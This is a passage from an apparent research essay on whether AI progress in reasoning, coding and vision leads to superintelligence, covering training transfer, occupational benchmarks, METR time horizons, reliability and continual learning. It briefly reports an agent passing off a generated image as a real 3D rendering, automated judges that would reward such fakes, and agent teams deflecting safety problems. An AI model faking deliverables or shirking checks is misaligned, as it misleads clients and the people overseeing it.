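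Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the work. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps in a formal language, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements in a long document. Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation, because a model this small has learned little law, and better reasoning can't supply a statute it never learned. Larger models have learned far more. But the researchers found that, within model families, gains in the training subject grew faster with size than gains in other subjects, so size alone may not solve the problem.

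The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with code but had little or no benefit for medical questions. The papers differ mainly in which other tests they counted.

### What later experiments add

*ROSS* (2026) suggests that training on mathematics transfers more widely than training on code. It retrained a model with 35 billion parameters on selected parts of the model's own earlier attempts. Retraining on mathematics raised every coding and instruction-following score measured. Retraining on code changed mathematics scores little, with one competition score falling by 1.8 points and two others rising by 1.6 and 2.7.

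*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a more cautious measure than raw scores, an accuracy that a model should statistically exceed on new questions. It covers mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. When models were trained on one subject and tested on another, this guaranteed accuracy was better than the base model's in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject, while SQL showed the least transfer to and from the others.

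However, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it on coding by 3.23%. So even the best-supported link, between mathematics and code, seems to depend on the model and how it is trained.

Narrow training can also teach a model habits that hurt it on other tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual problem at a time and tested them on six. Training on geometry transferred least and lowered performance in some other categories. In the worst cases, the model had learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere. Transfer was even rarer between games that take many turns.

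*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has the most important of these results for superintelligence, because it covers work that has no checkable answer. The experiments varied both the training questions and the source of the reward, which was either an automatic check or a reward model (a second network that estimates how good an answer is). Training on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when the reward came from an automatic check, open-ended answers improved up to a point and then stopped, whatever the training questions were. The models were small and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so a leading model may improve further before it stops. Still, the success of training with automatic checks in mathematics gives little reason to expect the same success in open-ended work.

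Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 points. On the benchmark with the longest tasks, some of which would take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one before the training.

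Before training, the model's failures on one of these benchmarks were mostly near misses, with the typical failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model tended to drop a requirement or test only the cases its code already handled, and it did this less after training. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about programming.

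All six benchmarks tested work with code and command lines, so the experiment can't show that the habit of finishing and checking carries over to office work without code, though it would be useful there. The same group has reported transfer in the other direction, where training on office work with no programming in it raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and have an interest in finding that a small amount of good data produces large gains.

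Together, the experiments support something between the deep and contingent worlds. Skills do transfer, most strongly among subjects with exact answers. This fits the seed reading, because much of AI research is mathematics and code. Research taste is the exception, because choosing a promising direction is open-ended work, which training on checkable problems seems to improve least.

A mostly contingent world would not refute the claim about superintelligence either, because developers could train models on every occupation in turn, provided they can get suitable practice material. Epoch AI doubts that this strategy has any limit in principle, but it points out that developers would have to pay for every improvement. This makes the route more expensive than the slogan "solve reasoning and coding" implies, and Epoch AI adds that progress would continue only while investment did.

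### What a list of human abilities includes

Another way to test breadth is to list the full range of human mental abilities and check how many the four capabilities cover. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test data, and gives each a weight of 10%. The scores in the table below are the paper's, and the last column matches each ability to the nearest of the four capabilities.

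| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Nearest capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | None, though search helps |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None, but language models already have it |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Reasoning |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Reasoning |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Multimodality, in part |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | None |
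| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | None, though search helps |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Multimodality |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Multimodality |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | None |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Coding and tool use aren't among the ten abilities. Perfect scores in reasoning, sight and hearing alone would have raised GPT-5's total from 57% to 70%. Perfect working memory as well would have raised it to 76%. GPT-5 lost the other 24 points on storing long-term memories (where it scored zero), speed on simple tasks, retrieving knowledge without making things up, and general knowledge (where it lost one point).

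On this definition, the four capabilities are clearly not enough for AGI. The definition is demanding because it requires the abilities that people have and is meant to exclude compensatory strategies. But an employer would not mind whether a machine remembered a fact or looked it up. If notes and search engines work well enough in practice, a system could do an educated adult's job and still score below 100%.

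The equal weights are also a choice. A system that scores 90% in total could be slightly weak everywhere or unable to form a lasting memory, and these weaknesses would affect its work very differently. The scores are more than a year old, and later models' results on mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles suggest that at least the reasoning score would now be higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level cognition and do not predict which jobs AI can automate. Researchers have built tests based on jobs to help answer that second question.

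### Tests across many occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* is the evidence most favourable to the breadth argument. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the American economy. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a human professional's. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In an updated set, the best model won or tied roughly 74%. Skill in code and mathematics alone would not make a model competitive with experienced professionals in dozens of occupations, but these results don't show whether the broader skill transferred from those subjects or came from practice on other kinds of work.

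AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

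That is a sixfold rise in less than a year, but better models are only part of the reason. The newer agents also had a better setup, with a desktop of more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review. Developers have since released two successors to Fable 5, so the current figure is probably higher.

In one failed project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. In another, a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering.

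An automated judge would often have accepted such work. One that the Center for AI Safety built and calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did, because detecting a fake requires opening the project in the right software and examining it. A developer who used that judge as the source of reward in training would teach the model to fake renderings.

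GDPval gives 74% and the Remote Labor Index 16% because they differ in the models tested, the fields covered and the standard for success. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects end in a 3D model, a video or a piece of music, where AI models are weak, and the client has to be willing to accept the entire package. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. The whole job includes working out what the client wants and gathering the files, which somebody has already done for these tasks.

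Epoch AI tried to include more of that untidiness by testing six models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That was a large improvement on February, when AI failed every task in a smaller version of the experiment. But an article that meets two-thirds of its requirements is usually not publishable, so 65% is further from automation than it sounds. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both successors still fell short of the employee standard, although they have the two highest scores on Epoch's general index.

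A model can get better at reasoning and still do worse at office work. GPT-6 Astra far surpassed earlier models at unfamiliar puzzles, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that it led several tests of coding and business software. But on the company's version of GDPval, a test of office work, Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task where its predecessor took 45, so it may have stopped too early rather than lost ability.

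### Strange intelligence

Researchers call this very uneven ability jaggedness. The tasks that are hard for models aren't always the ones that are hard for people. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

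The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls such a profile "strange intelligence" and warns against judging it by human patterns. If a person can't count the letters in a word, we reasonably assume that they can't do graduate physics, because those abilities go together in people. That assumption fails for AI, so a ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a brilliant exam result prove that it has any ability beyond the exam. Schwitzgebel takes general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which he thinks no single number can capture.

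Schwitzgebel's argument is a good corrective both to critics who conclude from a collection of silly errors that AI is narrow and to anyone who concludes from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it is broad. But the argument discounts only isolated failures. When models fall short on most of a varied sample of freelance projects, the failures are not isolated, and they count against breadth on Schwitzgebel's own definition.

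Jaggedness also matters more for some routes to superintelligence than for others. A system that is far better than people at most things but cannot transcribe a song is not superintelligent if the standard is every cognitive task, though it could meet the AI Futures Project's threshold of 95% of remote jobs. Running a million copies doesn't close the gap, since every copy has it. Automated research might close it, unless the research requires the missing skill.

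## Reliability on long tasks

A system can have every skill that a job requires and still fail at the job, because a long job gives it many chances to make a mistake. This is the main objection to the argument's third step, that AI stays reliable through long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and nobody repairs them. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then

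*p*^*n*.

If *p* is 0.99, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

Checking each step makes an agent much more reliable on long tasks. If the checks catch nine in ten errors and the agent repairs those, the rate of surviving errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The agent then completes 100 steps without an uncorrected error about 90% of the time.

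By the same arithmetic, tests of single steps can understate progress. An agent that completes each step with probability *p* has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps in a row, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The second agent can do jobs ten times as long but would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and also test whether real models behave as the formula predicts. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The exercise needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates the ability to keep carrying out instructions. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when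 the smaller ones had been perfect on the first turn.

But the errors weren't independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in a model's history, it made more mistakes. Using a bigger model didn't fix this, but using one that reasons before it answers largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

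### Measuring length in human hours

The steps in real jobs vary in size, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no reliable timing. An agent then attempts every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt pass or fail.

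The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula, which for a task of length *t* amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *β*, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, so its *β* was about 1.

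A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take about two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Somebody who knew it would often be quicker, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task under METR's definition, because a thousand people could do them at once.

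A model's success rate varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whether agents have a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that agents may fail more often at longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far they have already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have only a 25% chance of completing two such tasks in a row, because it would have to succeed at both.

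On this model the success rate for a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*50), where *T*50 is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate *q* is therefore

*T*(*q*) = *T*50 × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5).

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
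| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that can complete week-long tasks half the time could thus complete tasks of about half an hour 99% of the time. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides this time horizon by ten, and it takes a little over three doublings to make up the difference. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that each extra nine would take about two years. At the latest reported pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about one year.

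The constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord's formula predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter, which was within the margin of error. The model did not fit the human results. The professionals in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

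It fits later models poorly too. METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 gives a 50% horizon of just under twelve hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, which is a tenth and not a third. By then Ord had already changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis that let the hazard change during a task and found that it fell for every model. The horizon formula then becomes

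*T*(*q*) = *T*50 × (ln(*q*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*),

where *k* = 1 brings back the constant hazard and a smaller *k* means that the hazard falls faster. The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, with little change over the years, and the estimate for people is about 0.37.

On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed 0.1% of the time, one with a *k* of 0.6 about 6% of the time, and a person about 20% of the time. On short tasks, a *k* of 0.6 would make models less reliable than a constant hazard would, and their 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of their 50% horizon.

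One explanation for the human figure is that people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Another, also from Ord, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Failures on the harder tasks come early, so the average hazard falls even though no individual attempt becomes safer as it goes on. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that this mixture of difficulties explains at least part of the fall for AI models.

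Nobody knows the 99% horizon of current models. For Opus 4.6, Ord's original formula gives about ten minutes, while METR's fitted curve, extended to 99%, gives about twenty seconds. METR doesn't report the figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes and reports that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated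 AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

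The exact horizons are much less certain than their growth. When METR measured Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrained the upper end of the estimate. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that suite was unreliable, which is one reason it has since added longer tasks.

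METR's own checks show that the fit was sensitive to results on a few tasks. When its analyst replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% one. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the 50% horizon to about seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 was unusually good at a handful of research-engineering problems among them.

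The human timings are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried such errors through the whole calculation and found that a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

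The doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

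The 80% horizon, which matters more to anyone who wants to delegate work, is more disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones pull the average success rate down. For one leading model of late 2025, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave about five. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, built on similar principles, gave figures for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the critic had mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length someone had guessed.

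The growth is therefore well established for software tasks with automatic scoring. "A working week" is a round figure that could be off by a factor of two or more, and it is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time.

### Messier work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, give the agent everything it needs, and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

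METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including operating a computer through its screen and driving a car. Horizons on these tasks also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If a model's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, a 40-hour horizon in software corresponds to 24 minutes in that occupation. This weakens the claim about superintelligence less than it might seem to, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. At the present pace, that occupation would be about two years behind software, provided its horizon grows as fast.

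That proviso is doubtful for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models of a year earlier were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict, unless a design can reach the bar and still be of no use to them. Even by the more favourable assessment, models went only from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year when software horizons grew roughly tenfold.

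Work inside the AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, METR's horizons extrapolated to current models are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios are unreliable because the 80% horizons are disputed by about a factor of ten, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

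### Failing at easy things

A long job contains many steps that seem too easy to be worth checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on steps of this kind, using 544 questions. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

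Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%.

Compounding errors explain most of that drop, since four independent answers at 97% accuracy would all be right about 89% of the time. The exam therefore shows that 97% is a low score for a step an agent has to repeat, not that models are erratic in some new way. An agent that reads the screen fifty times during a job, at 97% accuracy each time, would avoid any misreading about 22% of the time. Real screens are probably easier to read than the exam's images, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model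 had already got wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses in vision. Vision therefore remains the weakest of the four capabilities, as it was in October 2025, though models now fail a much smaller share of easy questions.

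### Repairing errors

Developers can keep errors from compounding by catching them early. If an agent does the 1,000-step job with 99% accuracy per step and its work is checked only at the end, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average to get the whole job right. If the job is instead divided into 100 stages of ten steps, with a perfect check after each, the agent completes a stage correctly about 90% of the time and repeats the ones that fail. It then finishes the job with about 11% more work than an agent that never makes mistakes.

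The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. To have an even chance of writing it without an error, an author could average no more than about one error per 25 million lines. No person or machine is that reliable, but Alpöge and Claude didn't need to be, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the author can try again.

The critical assumption is that the check is perfect. Software tests are the nearest equivalent in ordinary programming, and they catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. They would catch a fault in the online shop's telephone orders, for example, only if somebody had thought to test those orders.

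Retries help on the third of tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded, as long as something can identify the successes. On the third where it always failed, they would only have increased the cost. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models always found the right answer when given repeated tries, so they can answer the questions but don't do so consistently. But identifying the right answer to a question about steam on mugs requires accurate visual perception.

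A model can also check its own work. This works well when checking is easier than doing, as when a program either runs or crashes. It works badly when the weakness that caused an error also affects the check. For example, a model that misreads a number in a screenshot may well misread it the same way when checking. Adding a second agent as a critic doesn't fully solve this, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had one and still succeeded on only 16% of projects.

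*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, also seen in human groups, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected the problems they met. Giving them a group chat or having them criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

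Two other changes did help. In one, the researchers named an agent as safety lead, which makes it clear whose job the checking is. In the other, a coordinating agent published a safety specification, which makes it clear what the team has to check. The study measured safety, not how much work the teams finished, but an agent that leaves a safety problem to its colleagues will probably also leave them to catch a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. For the scale reading, this means that a million copies do not automatically check one another. Somebody has to organise the checking, though human organisations have the same difficulty and can still do work as complex as building aircraft.

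### Whether superintelligence has to be reliable

People are not very reliable on long tasks either. The professionals in METR's tests failed many of the longer tasks, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with that human success rate. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the people were. On that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people were contractors new to the project, working alone under time pressure. A company would give an important job to someone who knows it and ask a colleague to review the result.

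Human institutions use review to produce work more reliable than the people in them, and a superintelligence could do the same. The DeepMind definition allows a superintelligence to consist of many instances, so each one can be wrong one time in ten if the others can find the mistakes with reasonable effort. Superintelligence therefore doesn't need human-like reliability at every step when work is easy to verify, and mathematics already works this way.

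In much other work, checking a result is difficult or slow. A surgeon can't try an operation fifty times and keep the best result, and a driverless car can't undo a collision. A company that follows bad strategic advice may not find out for years. A system doing such work has to be right most of the time on its first attempt, so meeting the direct reading, which covers virtually every cognitive task, requires much better reliability than current models have.

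The seed reading requires less reliability, because research can succeed even if nine experiments out of ten fail, as long as the tenth is a real improvement and the researchers can tell. They can tell within minutes whether a piece of low-level code is faster. Testing a new way of training a large model may take weeks and a lot of computing power, and a small bug can make a good idea look bad. An automated researcher with a 50% success rate would therefore be extremely useful for speeding up low-level code, but could waste a lot of money testing new training methods.

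## Learning and remembering after training

Suppose the agent that fixed the online shop's discounts gets another job there a month later. A human programmer would remember that telephone orders skip the basket. The agent won't know this unless somebody saved a note, because its training ended before it saw the shop's code. Perceiving, reasoning, using tools and coding don't include lasting learning from experience, so a system could be excellent at all four and still start each job without what it learned on earlier ones.

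Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of this objection from personal experience in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at work that should have suited them. A new human editor might start no better, but editors notice what the audience likes and improve. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good partway through the essay, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

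The essay compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing the next student written instructions. No instructions would be good enough. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Patel shortened the timelines considerably in November 2026, but the objection can be judged separately from the dates.

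### What an agent keeps

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test described below, gives a compact way to state the problem. A learner consists of its weights, or parameters, *θ* and whatever it stores outside them, *s*. Experience *e* changes both:

(*θ*, *s*) → *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*).

In most agents people use today, *θ* stays the same from one job to the next, so everything the agent learns has to go into *s*.

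The simplest place to store what a model learns after training is the context window, the text and other input that the model can process at once. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples there, which is why Patel's essays improved within a session. But the window is finite, and in the standard design the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in five days.

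When the window fills up, the surrounding software usually has the model summarise its history and continue from the summary. The agent can also keep files of notes, save procedures that worked, or search a store of old documents and copy the relevant ones into the window. All of these methods lose information. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimisation after summarising, because the summary left out the reason for it. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its earlier reasoning than when it kept only its own notes, which suggests that the loss can be large even for a very capable model.

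Developers do update a model's weights, but in batches. In Sequoia Capital's *A Model For Everyone* (2026), Ronak Malde, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, calls this "pseudo continual learning" and compares it to a paper road map that can't change the route mid-trip.

### Why changing the weights is hard

The obvious remedy is to train the model on each day's experience. A model with two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Its output is

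*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and both weights start at 1, so it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Now somebody trains it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The model gets the new example right and now answers 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but nothing in the new example points towards them.

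Training a neural network on something new can change the weights it relied on for earlier tasks, so it gets worse at them. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Language models have billions of weights, but they also use the same weights for many different things. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models were trained in several successive rounds. Their domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse, and among models with one to seven billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more. Later training also eroded the models' safety training.

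Some of the forgetting is less serious than it looks. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues cite, the model still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost, but had stopped applying it to the old task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this.

The two-weight model shows why several remedies for forgetting might work. If the trainer mixes the old example with the new one, training finds 3 and −1. This method, called replay, has helped models of up to ten billion parameters learn large new collections of text with very little loss on the old material. Another method allows only changes that keep the old answers the same. In the two-weight model, that means raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, which also leads to 3 and −1. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation because the model trains on its own attempts, as in the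 mathematics experiments of Huan and colleagues.

These methods suit occasional large updates. A person can learn from one remark by a colleague, but for a model to do the same, a developer would have to decide after every remark which old data to rehearse alongside it. Rehearsing all of it would be impractical because retraining on old and new data together is slow and expensive, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

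A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. After long training on changing tasks, some of its units stop responding to almost any input, and training can no longer adjust them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and colleagues developed continual backpropagation to prevent this. It trains the network as usual but keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output. Every so often, it replaces a tiny share of the least useful units with new random ones, so the network always has some units ready to learn. The new units' outgoing connections start at zero, so the swap barely disturbs what the network already does.

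### Sutton and Javed's case for starting again

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, told Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he thinks language models can't learn on the job, so we will need a new architecture no matter how much we scale them, and that architecture will make a separate training phase unnecessary. He later left John Carmack's company Keen, in July 2026, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

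Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed explained the reasoning in Sequoia Capital's August 2026 interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is an approximation that it has to keep correcting as it encounters new parts of the world. They call synthetic training data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

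*The Oak Architecture* proposes an agent in which every component learns all the time. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how much a single experience can change it, and the agent learns the step sizes too. In principle this could reduce forgetting, since a weight that holds settled knowledge could become hard to change while others stay flexible.

Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The algorithm itself doesn't support a claim that strong, because replacing idle units keeps a network able to learn but doesn't stop new training from overwriting the busy ones. Oak Lab's founders estimate that their target, a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, is five to ten years away. Javed argues that the big laboratories can't follow because a new paradigm does worse before it does better. That may be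 true, but an approach that will never work would also do worse at this stage.

The big world hypothesis is a good argument that a system has to keep updating, but a weaker one that the updates have to go into the weights. For example, a shop's stock changes every day, and its staff look it up instead of memorising it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it never changes.

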